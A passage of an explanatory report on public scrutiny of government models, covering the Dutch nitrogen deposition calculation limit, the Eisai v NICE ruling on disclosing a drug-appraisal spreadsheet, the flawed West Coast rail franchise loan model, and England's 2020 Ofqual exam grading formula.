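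Their main concern was the accumulation of small amounts. Suppose ten farmers around a reserve each plan a larger barn that would add 0.4 moles to the same hectare. Today Calculator reports 0.40 for each of them, and all ten need an assessment. If it rounded to whole moles, it would report 0 for each, and the total would come to 0 instead of 4 moles, or 56 grams of nitrogen per hectare per year. Ten barns of 0.6 moles would each round up to 1, for a total of 10 instead of 6, but their owners would still have to apply for permits, so only the amounts rounded down would escape assessment.

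Four moles is about 0.25% of the average deposition of 1,535 moles that the government once forecast for 2020, but Dutch judges presume that any addition to an overloaded site may harm it unless research shows otherwise. A study for the provinces expected the new limit to raise average deposition very slightly and leave the forecasts for 2030 unchanged, but to cause significant increases in some places. These would come mainly from livestock farms that already hold unused rights to keep more animals and are prevented from doing so only by the nitrogen rules. The existing limit also lets small additions build up unseen, though on a smaller scale, since a thousand projects of 0.004 moles would together add 4 moles.

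Backes and Petersen thought that judges could reason about this in two ways. The first starts from attribution. If no model can responsibly link such a small deposit to a source, an authority cannot take it into account when assessing that source and has no figures to add up. The extra nitrogen would then increase the state's general duty to restore the reserves, but would not block the individual project. The judges reasoned roughly like this, partly implicitly, when they accepted the 25 km limit.

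Judges could instead start from the Habitats Directive's requirement of certainty about a project's effects in combination with those of other projects. The difficulty of tracing 0.4 moles to one barn does not show that the ten barns together are harmless. On this reasoning, the new limit would be a worse scientific method than the present one because it systematically underestimates deposition. The two arguments differ over the purpose of the calculation, and the best available method for linking a deposit to a source can still be a poor one for ruling out harm.

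The authors declined to predict which argument would win. The 25 km ruling favours attribution, but the government had promised extra measures to reduce emissions when it introduced that limit, and this may have influenced the judges even though they did not mention it. The government's failure, year after year, to reduce deposition as much as the law requires favours the stricter view.

Backes and Petersen therefore advised the government to tie the limit to measures that prevent local increases, such as emission ceilings for livestock farms. The state would have to be certain of these measures before the extra nitrogen could arrive, and could not drop them later to save money without endangering the limit. Voluntary schemes such as buying out farmers would not be enough, since nobody can guarantee their effect on a particular reserve.

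A higher limit would also make small projects harder to contest. A farmer whose result rounds to zero would need neither a permit nor a notification, so a neighbour would have no decision to appeal against. Backes and Petersen expect the first challenge to come from someone who asks a province to act against a barn built without a permit. That person would first have to find out about the barn. The government has acknowledged that it could not monitor the limit's effect separately and would have to rely on national figures for total emissions and deposition. Those figures would show a rise in deposition around a reserve but not which farms caused it.

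### The plan for July 2027

Pressure to raise the limit grew during 2026. In June the parties ChristenUnie and JA21 prepared a motion asking the agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, not to wait any longer (Tiekstra, 2026, *Nieuwe poging snelle invoering rekenkundige ondergrens*). Later that month the cabinet promised to allow small amounts of nitrogen again by the end of 2027 (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kabinet*). On 3 November it brought the date forward to 1 July 2027, in an announcement that lists housing projects among those that would benefit (Rijksoverheid, 2026, *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar*). Many farmers who had only notified the authorities under the old programme, and whose farms the government has been trying to legalise since, would also benefit.

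The cabinet attached conditions to introducing the lower calculation limit. Parliament and the government must first finalise the new emission targets and the package of measures. Regulations for zones around vulnerable reserves, where farming will have to become less intensive, must be in force, and so must specific measures against unwanted regional increases in deposition. Backes and Petersen had recommended something very similar to that last condition. *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026), a report of 20 November in the farming paper Nieuwe Oogst, describes three hard conditions that the cabinet has to meet in time.

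Provinces have until September 2028 to draw up their own plans for the zones, more than a year after the limit would take effect, and national rules will apply only where they fail to do so. The first measurement of progress towards the 2035 emission targets is due in early 2028. If judges require certainty before the extra nitrogen arrives, the government will have to show that its measures against regional increases already work on their own in mid-2027. PBL, the national environmental assessment agency, examined the package as the cabinet presented it in June. PBL's *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik* (2026) concludes that the emission target for agriculture could come within reach if major reforms succeed, and that not every farm could afford the changes.

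The bill on the emission targets was still before the House of Representatives in late November. In a letter of 24 November, the government asked members to deal with it quickly (1848.nl, *Gevolgen bij laat aannemen ontwerpbegroting LVVN en spoedwet emissiedoelen*, 2026).

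## Two British spreadsheet models: drug appraisal and rail franchising

A drug company in England had nearly the opposite problem to the volunteers in the Peel, who could run the Dutch nitrogen model but could not see all its assumptions. The company had 70 pages on the design and assumptions of an economic model and a copy of the spreadsheet, but could not change the inputs in that copy. In May 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that this was unfair.

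### Cost per quality-adjusted life year

NICE, now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to pay for. Health service bodies normally have to fund a drug that NICE recommends, and if NICE refuses to recommend a drug, that strongly discourages doctors from prescribing it.

To compare treatments for different illnesses, NICE counts quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in poor health is a fraction of one. NICE divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it brings. According to the High Court's *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (Nice)* (2007), the general threshold at the time was about £20,000 per QALY. NICE looked for special reasons to approve a treatment between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY, and it rarely approved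 one above £30,000.

The disputed model covered drugs for Alzheimer's disease, including donepezil, which Eisai sold as Aricept. *Donepezil, rivastigmine, galantamine and memantine for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* (Longworth and Wailoo, 2009) gives the model's results. Over five years, the average cost for a patient with mild disease is £13,912 without donepezil and £17,825 with it. The drug adds 0.061 QALYs, equivalent to about 22 days in full health. The extra cost of £3,913 therefore comes to about £64,000 per QALY, more than twice the upper limit. In moderate disease the gain is the same but the extra cost is only £1,931, or about £32,000 per QALY.

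When the gain is this small, slight changes to it have a large effect on the cost per QALY. If donepezil added 0.07 QALYs in moderate disease instead of 0.061, the cost per QALY would drop to about £27,600, within the range NICE could approve.

Researchers at Southampton, who built the model in Excel, first estimated donepezil's cost per quality-adjusted life year at about £94,000 for mild and moderate patients together. NICE's appraisal committee asked for assumptions more favourable to the drugs, which lowered the estimate to £54,000. Early in 2005 NICE proposed to reject the drugs altogether and received more than 8,000 comments. Its staff then reran the model with further trial data and estimated £31,000 to £38,000 for moderate disease alone. In November 2006 NICE recommended donepezil and two similar drugs for moderate disease only. Much of the change in the estimate had come from choices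 about assumptions and patient groups, so Eisai had good reason to want to try others.

### What the read-only copy left out

NICE offered a "read-only" copy of the model to consultees, the organisations it invites to take part in an appraisal. Eisai asked for one in February 2005. Three weeks later it asked for a fully working copy, which NICE refused. Mrs Justice Dobbs, who heard the case in the High Court, called "read-only" a misnomer. Users could run the calculation, follow the formulas from cell to cell and see the result. They could not do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input while keeping the others fixed to see how much the result changes.

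Eisai wanted to check the formulas, find out which assumptions most affected the result, and enter its own data. For example, the model gave every patient the same yearly chance of dying, regardless of age or stage of disease. A reader of the model's description could object that this was unrealistic, but could not tell whether it affected the result. When Longworth and Wailoo later halved the death rate as a test, the cost per QALY in mild disease fell from £63,749 to £54,026. With a working copy, Eisai could have learnt that this objection would not win approval by itself.

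NICE replied that Eisai already had enough information to comment. The company had sent in detailed criticism at almost every stage, including an 18-page critique by a health economist, Professor Towse, who did not complain that he lacked a working copy. No other organisation had asked for one. Dobbs found this persuasive and rejected Eisai's complaint of unfairness in August 2007, although she upheld a separate one about discrimination. Her reasoning has some force, since an expert can criticise a model's assumptions from a good description, but cannot tell from it whether the formulas match. Eisai's representative had told NICE's appeal panel that this was the central issue.

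### The Court of Appeal's answer

Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, sets out NICE's further objections on appeal and the court's replies.

NICE's most substantial objection to disclosure was confidentiality. The Southampton researchers' institution owned the intellectual property, and NICE had accepted the model on that basis. The judges pointed out that the Secretary of State had commissioned and paid for the model, and that consultees already received the read-only version under a promise of confidentiality. Owners of other models had agreed to release them in the past. Even if a duty of confidence applied, the judges thought the public interest in a fair procedure would justify disclosure.

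NICE also estimated that releasing working copies would add two to three months to an appraisal, plus the work of responding to the consultees' findings. The judges accepted that release might cause extra work and delay. But this appraisal had already taken almost three years, and NICE could set deadlines and conditions for using the model. Lord Justice Richards wrote that if fairness otherwise required release, a court should be very slow to let administrative considerations of this kind stand in the way.

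Finally, NICE argued that checking the model was its own job and that a company with money at stake was the wrong body to do it. The judges held that consultees must be able to test a model's reliability themselves to comment on it in an informed way. NICE's chief executive had told the appeal panel that typically only about two members of the appraisal committee see an executable version. The rest rely on a staff briefing, so outside testers would have duplicated little work by the committee.

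NICE's general openness counted against it. In *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health*, Richards praised a "remarkable degree of disclosure" but added that this "cuts both ways". The disclosure showed how important the exercise was and made the withheld model stand out. The legal scholar Keith Syrett finds this somewhat paradoxical, because the commitment to transparency in NICE's own documents made it easier for judges to rule that NICE had acted unlawfully (Syrett 2011, *Health technology appraisal and the courts*).

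The court left the guidance in force. According to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*, once the time for a further appeal had run out, the court gave NICE 14 days to send the working model to all consultees, who then had 42 days to comment. NICE also had to pay Eisai's appeal costs and 60% of its High Court costs.

### What the working copy revealed

NICE released the model in November 2008. It then asked Longworth and Wailoo, health economists at the University of Sheffield, to judge the comments it received. They agreed that four things in the spreadsheet needed correcting.

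- The spreadsheet used a rate as if it were a probability. If patients move into full-time care at a steady rate of 0.10 a year, about 9.5% of them move within the year, not 10%, because the group still at home keeps shrinking. The correction hardly changed the results.
- The model drew each patient's age, sex and test score at random, along with quantities that really are unknown, such as the size of the drug's effect. A doctor knows how old a patient is. Averaging over all ages hid large differences between them.
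- Future costs and benefits count for less than present ones, but the spreadsheet ignored the first six months when it made this adjustment, and it treated some QALYs differently from others. Correcting this took the figure for mild disease from £63,749 to £60,607.
- The committee had asked for an extra benefit for treated patients who stayed out of full-time care. The formula multiplied this benefit by the number of such patients in the untreated group. Correcting it gave £61,060.

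The table shows the cost per QALY in the released model and after all four corrections.

| Drug and stage | Released model | Age 64 | Age 70 | Age 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donepezil, mild | £63,749 | £77,464 | £67,408 | £51,660 |
| Donepezil, moderate | £31,550 | £36,334 | £41,041 | £28,561 |
| Galantamine, mild | £59,108 | £71,404 | £63,916 | £48,574 |

For mild disease every figure was still far above £30,000. For moderate disease, where NICE had approved the drug, two of the three rose further above the limit. The corrections therefore gave NICE no reason to extend the guidance, and somebody could have cited them as a reason to narrow it. (The review has a slip of its own. Its conclusions give the starting figure for moderate disease as £35,500, while its tables have £31,550.)

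Eisai also noticed that the file did not match its documentation. A footnote in a technical report put the share of patients with behavioural symptoms at 30% and assumed the drugs reduced those symptoms by 20%, but the file for mild disease used 10% and 0%. Longworth and Wailoo confirmed the mismatch and ran the documented values as a sensitivity analysis, which lowered the cost per QALY by roughly £5,000 to £10,000. Another objection concerned the quality-of-life score for patients not yet in full-time care. Matching the score to the severity of the disease made the drug look better value in mild disease but worse in moderate disease, by £5,000 to £7,000.

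NICE's technical witness had said that users of the read-only copy could follow the formulas. If so, a patient reader could have found several of these mistakes without a working copy, but could not have corrected them to see whether they mattered. The detailed comments that led to the corrections came only after NICE released the working copy.

Longworth and Wailoo defined reliability narrowly. They called the model reliable if it did what NICE had told the committee it did, and they left alone any assumption that the committee had known about and accepted. These assumptions included the uniform death rate and most of the flaws that Eisai's consultants reported. Eisai and Pfizer's *Eisai Corporation of North America and Pfizer Inc. Decide not to Appeal* lists the flaws, including the use of six-month trials when longer ones existed and the assumption that patients had been ill for one year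 before treatment, when it could be nearly three. The working copy let the company measure the effect of such assumptions, but the committee still decided whether to change them.

NICE kept its guidance in June 2009. Its chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said that the comments had led to minor changes that did not make the drugs cost-effective in mild disease (Pharmafile's *NICE defies pressure and keeps restrictions on Alzheimer's* (2009)). He promised a full review as soon as possible if nobody appealed, and Eisai and its partner Pfizer did not appeal.

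For that review another academic group, PenTAG, built a new model. The manufacturers pointed out a logical inconsistency in its equations for how patients decline before they enter institutional care, and this time their technical criticism did change the result. PenTAG's *Alzheimer's disease donepezil, galantamine, rivastigmine and memantine review response* reports that the cost-effectiveness of all the drugs improved substantially after the group adjusted the model. NICE then reversed its position on mild disease. Scrip's *NICE U-turn on Alzheimer's guidance* attributes the reversal to new evidence and the new model, so the ruling was at most part of the reason.

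### How far the ruling reaches

In February 2009 the High Court considered a model of osteoporosis drugs that NICE had not shown to any consultee in any form. Its key data were equations for fracture risk that Professor John Kanis had developed but not yet published. Kanis had given them to the modellers in return for a signed promise of confidentiality, although neither side could later find its copy. The manufacturer Servier complained that it could not test the model.

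In the High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute* (2009), Mr Justice Holman agreed with NICE that it could not simply break a promise of confidentiality. NICE's chairman had argued that researchers and companies would otherwise stop sharing unpublished data, and patients would suffer from worse guidance. But Servier won because, as Syrett explains, the judge held that NICE must take all reasonable steps to obtain permission to disclose and had not done so. He ordered NICE to disclose the model to all consultees and let them comment. Confidentiality can therefore limit the duty to disclose, but an authority must press the data's owner for permission before relying on confidentiality.

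Later that year Bristol-Myers Squibb lost a similar case about abatacept, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. NICE had changed the company's own economic model and not released the altered version. The judge thought the company could still comment meaningfully because it had written the original and could run that with other assumptions. In December 2009 the Court of Appeal also distinguished Eisai in easyJet's complaint about the consultation on charges at Gatwick airport, treating the facts as different enough for another outcome. Eisai therefore gives no general right to a working copy of a model. Claimants have to show that the model was central to the decision and that they could not respond properly without a copy.

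The courts do not check the model themselves either. Syrett compared legal challenges to drug-funding bodies in Australia, England and New Zealand, and found that all four successful challenges were won on the grounds of unfair procedure. Judges regularly rejected complaints about the evidence. He also notes that the English rulings benefit a fairly small group, the consultees, and that NICE's reasons need only make sense to a technically informed reader.

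NICE changed its practice after the Eisai ruling and now gives consultees an executable version of the model on request, subject to the confidentiality of the data in it. NICE's *Pro-forma Response Executable Model*, a form from an evaluation of two antibiotics, shows the conditions. The model is confidential and belongs to the research unit that built it, and recipients may use it only to understand the evaluation. Patients and journalists outside the process do not get a copy.

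### The loan in the West Coast franchise

NICE's model eventually reached people with a motive to test it, but the Department for Transport withheld a model from the companies bidding for one of Britain's largest rail contracts. Mistakes in that model contributed to the cancellation of the competition.

On 3 October 2012 the transport secretary cancelled the competition to run passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line between London and Scotland. The department had chosen FirstGroup over Virgin, the existing operator, and Virgin had gone to court. While preparing their defence, officials found serious flaws in how they had calculated one part of the bids. Sam Laidlaw, chief executive of the energy company Centrica and lead non-executive member of the department's own board, led the inquiry.

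The dispute was over a loan. *West Coast* (2013), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that rail operators rely on ticket sales, so their income depends on the economy. The department feared that an operator would promise high payments to win the contract and then abandon it in a recession. It required the winner's parent company to provide a "subordinated loan facility", which the company would forfeit if the operator did so. Riskier bids were supposed to require larger loans.

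The contract also contained a new risk-sharing arrangement, under which payments would depend on how the economy performed. Officials had a model for setting up these payments, the GDP Resilience Model, and then used it for a different purpose, to decide how large each bidder's loan should be. The *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* devotes a chapter to the model's faults.

One fault was that officials read the model's results, which were in 2010 prices, as sums in the money of the day, so the loans came out much too small. With inflation of 3% a year, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £150 million in 2024 prices. The 2010-price figure could have been right for comparing scenarios but wrong as the amount to write into a contract.

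Another problem was the elasticity, a parameter for how strongly ticket revenue responds to the economy. With an elasticity of 1.8, revenue falls by 1.8% when national income falls by 1%. According to *The Laidlaw Inquiry Report Appendices*, the guidance for bidders adjusted their revenue forecasts with an elasticity of 1.8, from one edition of the rail industry's forecasting handbook. The model used 1.4, from a later edition, and the franchise agreement had 1.25, which corresponded to the model's 1.4. If national income falls 5% below the forecast, a hypothetical operator with revenue of £1 billion loses £90 million at 1.8 but only £70 million at 1.4. Any of these values may be defensible in its own setting, but using different values in different parts of a calculation makes it inconsistent.

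The department asked for £190 million from FirstGroup and £40 million from Virgin, but neither amount came directly from the model. According to the law firm news service Out-Law, Laidlaw found at the interim stage, among other things, that officials had not followed their own published guidance and had treated bidders inconsistently.

The bidders had written guidance and a "ready reckoner" for estimating the loan, but not the model. Laidlaw found these inadequate for predicting the likely size of the loan. Local Government Lawyer's *DfT was aware of risk of legal challenge over West Coast franchise* reports his finding that the department knew its process lacked transparency but went ahead, accepting the risk that a bidder would sue. Bidders employ their own modellers, and if they had seen the model, one of them would probably have raised awkward questions about the 2010 prices before the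 award. Instead, the government had to reimburse all four bidders, at an estimated cost of £40 million, and extend Virgin's contract while it started again.

The department also lacked openness internally. *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* (Forster, 2012) reports that the rail minister, Theresa Villiers, approved the award without knowing how officials had calculated the loan, and that some officials hid their concerns from senior managers and ministers. In *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the National Audit Office found unclear responsibilities and stretched resources as well as inadequate quality assurance. It expressly declined to say how large the loan should have been.

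### Lists of business-critical models

The Treasury's most senior official, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then reviewed how departments checked the models behind their policies. His March 2013 review counted 484 business-critical models, according to Government Business's *Making savings through smart forecasting*, and encouraged departments to publish lists of them. It also led to a working group that wrote the first edition of the AQuA Book in 2015.

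The Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA book* (2025) describes the current edition, which covers scoping, design, analysis, and delivery and sign-off. For each stage, the book sets out who is responsible for what and which checks they should make. It has new sections on uncertainty and "black box" models, and chapters on proportionality and culture. At the scoping stage, the transport officials would have had to ask whether a model for setting payments could also set the size of a loan. But the book is guidance, and officials on the West Coast contest had ignored guidance they had published themselves.

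The lists give outsiders a starting point. The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023), issued ten years after Macpherson's review, sets out which models they should cover. A model belongs on a list if it influences significant financial decisions, if the department needs it to carry out its business plan, or if an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. The GDP Resilience Model would have met at least two of these criteria. However, each department applies the test itself, and an annual list can easily miss a model that officials reuse for a new purpose during a franchise competition. The lists are also separate from the national register of algorithmic tools, so a spreadsheet may appear on only one of them.

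The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) reported 962 business-critical models on departments' central registers in 2021, about twice Macpherson's figure, though better record-keeping could explain much of the rise. The auditors found that publication was still patchy nine years after the review. Departments also often gave too little attention to uncertainty, so a decision could rest on a single estimate with no serious account of its possible error. In the drug appraisal, consultees could at least see a range of results for each assumption that NICE's staff had tested.

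Auditors have since tried to get more people inside government to question models. The National Audit Office's *Quality assurance of models* (2023) is a guide for audit committees, which oversee risk and financial control within a department. It makes them responsible for finding out whether the department has a suitable system for checking its models and uses it. A committee can do this without publishing anything, which helps when models contain commercial bids, but losing bidders learn nothing from the process.

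Some departments do publish lists of their business-critical models. The Ministry of Defence (2025) issued a new list, drawn up under its older criteria because the work was finished before the new AQuA Book came out in July 2025. The list replaces all earlier ones, so readers need a copy of the previous list to see which models have been removed.

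## England's 2020 exam grading model

On the day pupils in England received their A-level results in August 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, published more than 300 pages about the statistical model used in grading. The publication included the formula, the tests of the model and the alternatives Ofqual had rejected. Four days later, the model's grades were replaced with those of the pupils' teachers.

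### Why Ofqual did not simply use teachers' grades

In March 2020 the government closed schools because of the coronavirus and cancelled the summer exams. About 950,000 pupils were due to take GCSEs, usually at 16, and about 275,000 were due to take A levels, usually at 18. A-level grades largely determine university places. The education secretary directed Ofqual to apply a common approach to all schools and, as far as possible, to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years.

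Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the pupils within each grade. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual's technical report on the model, explains why Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades. In studies of earlier predictions, about a third of teachers' estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low, but teachers were fairly good at judging which pupils would do better than others. If a teacher predicts A, B and C for three pupils who would have got B, C and D, all three grades are wrong but the ranking is correct, so anyone who knows how many of each grade the class would have earned can correct them.

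Teachers' grade estimates in 2020 were generous. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share of A-level grades at A* would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a pupil at a strict school would have lost out to an equally good pupil at a lenient one. Lowering all grades by the same amount would have preserved that unfairness. Ofqual therefore decided to calculate a separate grade distribution for each subject in each school, and to use the teachers' ranking of pupils to assign the grades.

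### The formula

For each grade, the exam boards calculated the share of a school's pupils who should get that grade or a better one:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

- C is the share of the school's earlier pupils who achieved the grade or better in that subject. For A levels it covers the previous three years.
- p is the share of those earlier pupils who would have achieved it if they had done as well as pupils with similar earlier results did nationally.
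- q is the same calculation for this year's pupils.
- r is the share of pupils whose earlier results the boards could find, among the past pupils or among this year's, whichever share is lower.

To calculate p and q, the boards sorted A-level pupils into ten bands by their average GCSE result and looked up how each band had done nationally. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of the top band achieved an A or better, compared with 6.7% of the fifth band. In a class with five pupils from each of these two bands, about 43% would be expected to achieve an A or better.

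Suppose 20% of a school's earlier pupils achieved an A or better, so C is 20%. The national pattern would have predicted 22% for those pupils (p) and predicts 25% for this year's pupils (q), who have slightly better GCSEs. The boards have earlier results for 80% of pupils, so r is 0.8. P is then 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × (20% + 25% − 22%), or 22.4%. The formula simplifies to C + r(q − p), which is the school's past result plus a correction for a stronger or weaker intake. The correction is smaller when the boards have earlier results for fewer pupils.

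In a class of 25, 22.4% is 5.6 pupils, which the boards rounded to six. The six pupils whom the teachers ranked highest get an A or better and the seventh gets a B, even if her teachers had estimated an A. The formula does not use the teachers' estimated grades. Finally, the boards shifted the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's results close to a national prediction, and pupils nearest a boundary moved first. The sixth pupil is just above the A boundary, so she would be among the first to drop to a B if it rose.

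Ofqual's own worked example shows the effect at the other end of the scale. Of the school's 89 earlier pupils, four had failed to get any grade. This year's 35 pupils have better GCSEs, and the formula gives 96.9% of them an E or better. That leaves about one pupil, so the one ranked last fails, before any national shift, whatever grade her teachers had put down. (The example contains a slip. The past share at A or better is 19.1% at the start and 19.7% later on, though this changes nobody's grade.)

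The formula also made no adjustment for trends in a school's results. Ofqual had found that fewer than 1% of schools improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016, and concluded that it could not reliably predict which ones would keep improving. A school that was improving therefore got no credit for it, except where its new pupils had better earlier results.

### Small classes

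Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes because the results of a few past pupils are a poor guide to those of the next few. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the past data, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. Pupils got their teachers' grades if this mean was below 5. The model alone set the grade distribution if the mean was above 15, and between those values the weight shifted gradually from teachers' grades to the model.

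In a class of three with nine past pupils, the harmonic mean of the two numbers is 4.5, so the teachers' grades stand. A class of five with 15 past pupils has a mean of 7.5, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 75%. If the teachers put 40% of that class at A or better and the formula puts 20% there, the combined figure is 35%. With ten current pupils and 30 past pupils, the mean is 15 and the teachers' grades have no weight.

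Ofqual expected the rule that let small classes keep their teachers' grades to raise results, because it thought those grades would be generous. It could have offset the rise by marking down pupils in larger classes, but it decided that this would penalise them for the leniency shown to others. The effect varied by subject. In Latin, where 72% of schools had classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, the share of A grades or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In music it was 17.5 points above. In mathematics, where only 9% of schools had such small classes, the difference was 0.4 points.

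### How Ofqual chose and tested the model

Ofqual compared eleven versions of the calculation. Three, including the one it chose, started from a school's past results. Five used regression, a method of fitting an equation to past data, to predict marks from pupils' earlier results. The other three used regression to predict the probability of each grade.

To compare versions of the model, Ofqual and the exam boards used data from earlier years to predict the known 2019 results. They counted how often the predicted grade exactly matched the real one in four A-level subjects (biology, French, drama and religious studies) and four GCSE subjects (English language, mathematics, history and music). The three versions based on past results did well throughout. Two of the regression versions came close, but another could not be fitted to the GCSE data. The boards also had to run the same calculation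 for up to 157 qualifications at once, which favoured a method that needed no fitting.

Ofqual then compared how two of the versions based on past results affected different groups. In GCSE English, one version underestimated the share of students at grade 4 or above by 0.08 percentage points for each extra percentage point of girls in a school, and the other by 0.14. Such differences were small, but they mostly favoured the first version, and Ofqual chose it.

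The test had a serious weakness. Teachers had not ranked the 2019 pupils, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. The test showed how well the formula predicted a school's distribution of grades, but it assumed that teachers would rank every pupil perfectly, as Ofqual acknowledged in its report. Teachers make mistakes, so the model was almost certainly less accurate in 2020 than in the test.

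In every subject that Ofqual plotted, fewer than 80% of the predicted grades were exactly right, even with perfect rankings. Ofqual's summary used a looser measure, the share of predictions within one grade of the actual result. This share was above 90% in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries. It was also above 90% in 12 of 22 GCSE subjects, and at least 99% in English language, English literature and mathematics. Ofqual attributed the weaker GCSE figures mainly to the larger number of grades. In a subject with 30,000 pupils, 90% accuracy on this measure would leave 3,000 with predictions two or more grades away from their actual result.

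Ofqual replied that exam grades are uncertain too. It found that its model matched pupils' actual grades exactly roughly as often as ordinary marking gives the same grade as a senior examiner. This is a fair point about average error. But a pupil who suspects a marking error can normally ask for a review of her script, which was impossible in 2020 because there were no scripts.

### What schools knew before results day

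In spring 2020, months before results came out, Ofqual announced that it would adjust teachers' grades using each school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment. In May it said how many years of data it would use. Ofqual's *Guidance for teachers, students, parents and carers* (2020) covered the teachers' part of the process. After consulting the public on its aims, Ofqual made clear that being transparent and easy to explain had a lower priority than its other aims, such as accuracy and a common approach.

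Shortly before the results came out, Ofqual added a short film and a factsheet. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) explains that the regulator held back the precise details because some schools would otherwise try to work out their results early. Ofqual therefore published the full method and its test results on 13 August, the same day as the A-level grades. Pupils also did not know in advance what grades their teachers had given them, because Ofqual had told schools not to disclose them.

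### The results and their withdrawal

The model lowered about 281,000 of teachers' A-level grades (39.1%). Most fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. It left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Of the resulting grades, 27.6% were an A or better, 10 percentage points below the teachers' figure but still higher than in 2019.

The rise was uneven. The table covers schools and colleges that had A-level pupils in each of the last three years.

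| Type of school | A or better, 2019 | A or better, 2020 | Change | Change at C or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Ofqual remarked that the types of school also differ in a normal year, but the changes at A or better for these five types were within 0.8 points of each other in 2019 and up to 4.4 points apart in 2020. The rule for small classes probably explains much of the gap, since independent schools tend to have small A-level classes and colleges large ones. Ofqual's analysis of pupils by background found no evidence that the process introduced bias, because the differences between groups changed about as much as they did between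 2018 and 2019. The two findings are compatible, since a model can leave the gap between rich and poor pupils about as wide as before and still favour the pupils of fee-paying schools at the top grades.

Pupils could not challenge the grade or ranking their teachers gave them. Their school could appeal if it or the exam board had made a mistake with the data or the procedure, or if it could show that its earlier pupils were not representative of its 2020 pupils. Ofqual expected appeals to change far fewer grades than in a normal year. Pupils could also sit an exam in the autumn, but this was too late for most university courses starting that year.

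On 17 August the authorities abandoned the model and decided to award the teachers' grades. The decision also superseded the appeals guidance, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) describes the final grade as the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, so pupils whose grades the model had raised kept the higher grade. At least 37.7% of A-level grades were therefore an A or better, compared with 25.2% the year before. The decision brought back the unfairness that the model was meant to remove, because it again disadvantaged pupils with strict teachers and pupils from other years who would compete with the 2020 pupils for places and jobs.

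### The statistics regulator's review

On 12 August, the day before the results, the Office for Statistics Regulation declined to review the grading models. It explained that overseeing how public bodies use models in their operations was not part of its role (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2020). On 14 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked it to reconsider. The regulator agreed, but excluded individual pupils' results and the policy decision about how to award grades from its review.

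The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) covers England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which all used statistical models before reverting to the schools' grades. The regulator found that the teams had acted with integrity under severe time pressure, but had placed too little public emphasis on the limits of their models and had not exposed the methods to a wide enough range of experts. They had checked results mainly in aggregate, with little human review of individual cases before results day, and had relied on appeals to resolve remaining problems. The regulator thought it predictable that the press would focus on pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' estimates, and said officials should have looked into such cases beforehand.

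The regulator's recommendations include consulting the National Statistician about advanced models of high public value and, in line with the AQuA Book, making clear who commissions a model and who builds it. The regulator also worried that public bodies would avoid models altogether. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

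### Whether earlier publication would have helped

Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reports that Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, said the lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students and threatened trust in statistics. There is a good case that Ofqual could have published more, and sooner. Schools might have used the formula to work out their grades early, but they could not have done so from the accuracy figures or a description of the 2019 test. Publishing details after early June, when schools had already submitted their grades, would not have led them to submit different ones, a worry the Office for Statistics Regulation mentions. Results day was still two months away, so outside statisticians would have had time to point out that the test assumed perfect rankings and that the rule for small classes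 would help some kinds of school more than others.

However, people could make the most common objection without knowing such details. Anyone who followed the plans could have known for months that a pupil's grade would depend on how earlier pupils at her school had done. Ofqual had asked the public whether statistical evidence should outweigh teachers' grades, and 54% of responses agreed. Anger became widespread only after pupils saw their own results. The Office for Statistics Regulation observed that where regulators tested public acceptance, they mostly asked about the process, not its effect on individuals.

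Full disclosure would also have given a pupil very little to contest. The seventh pupil in the class of 25 could have checked that the class was due six grades of A or better and that her teachers had ranked her seventh, but the past results and the arithmetic were correct. To challenge her grade successfully, she would have had to show that she or her class was better than the school's record and the pupils' GCSEs suggested, and the usual evidence for that was the exam she had not been allowed to sit. A Dutch farmer, by contrast, could point to a wrong input or argue for a different parameter.

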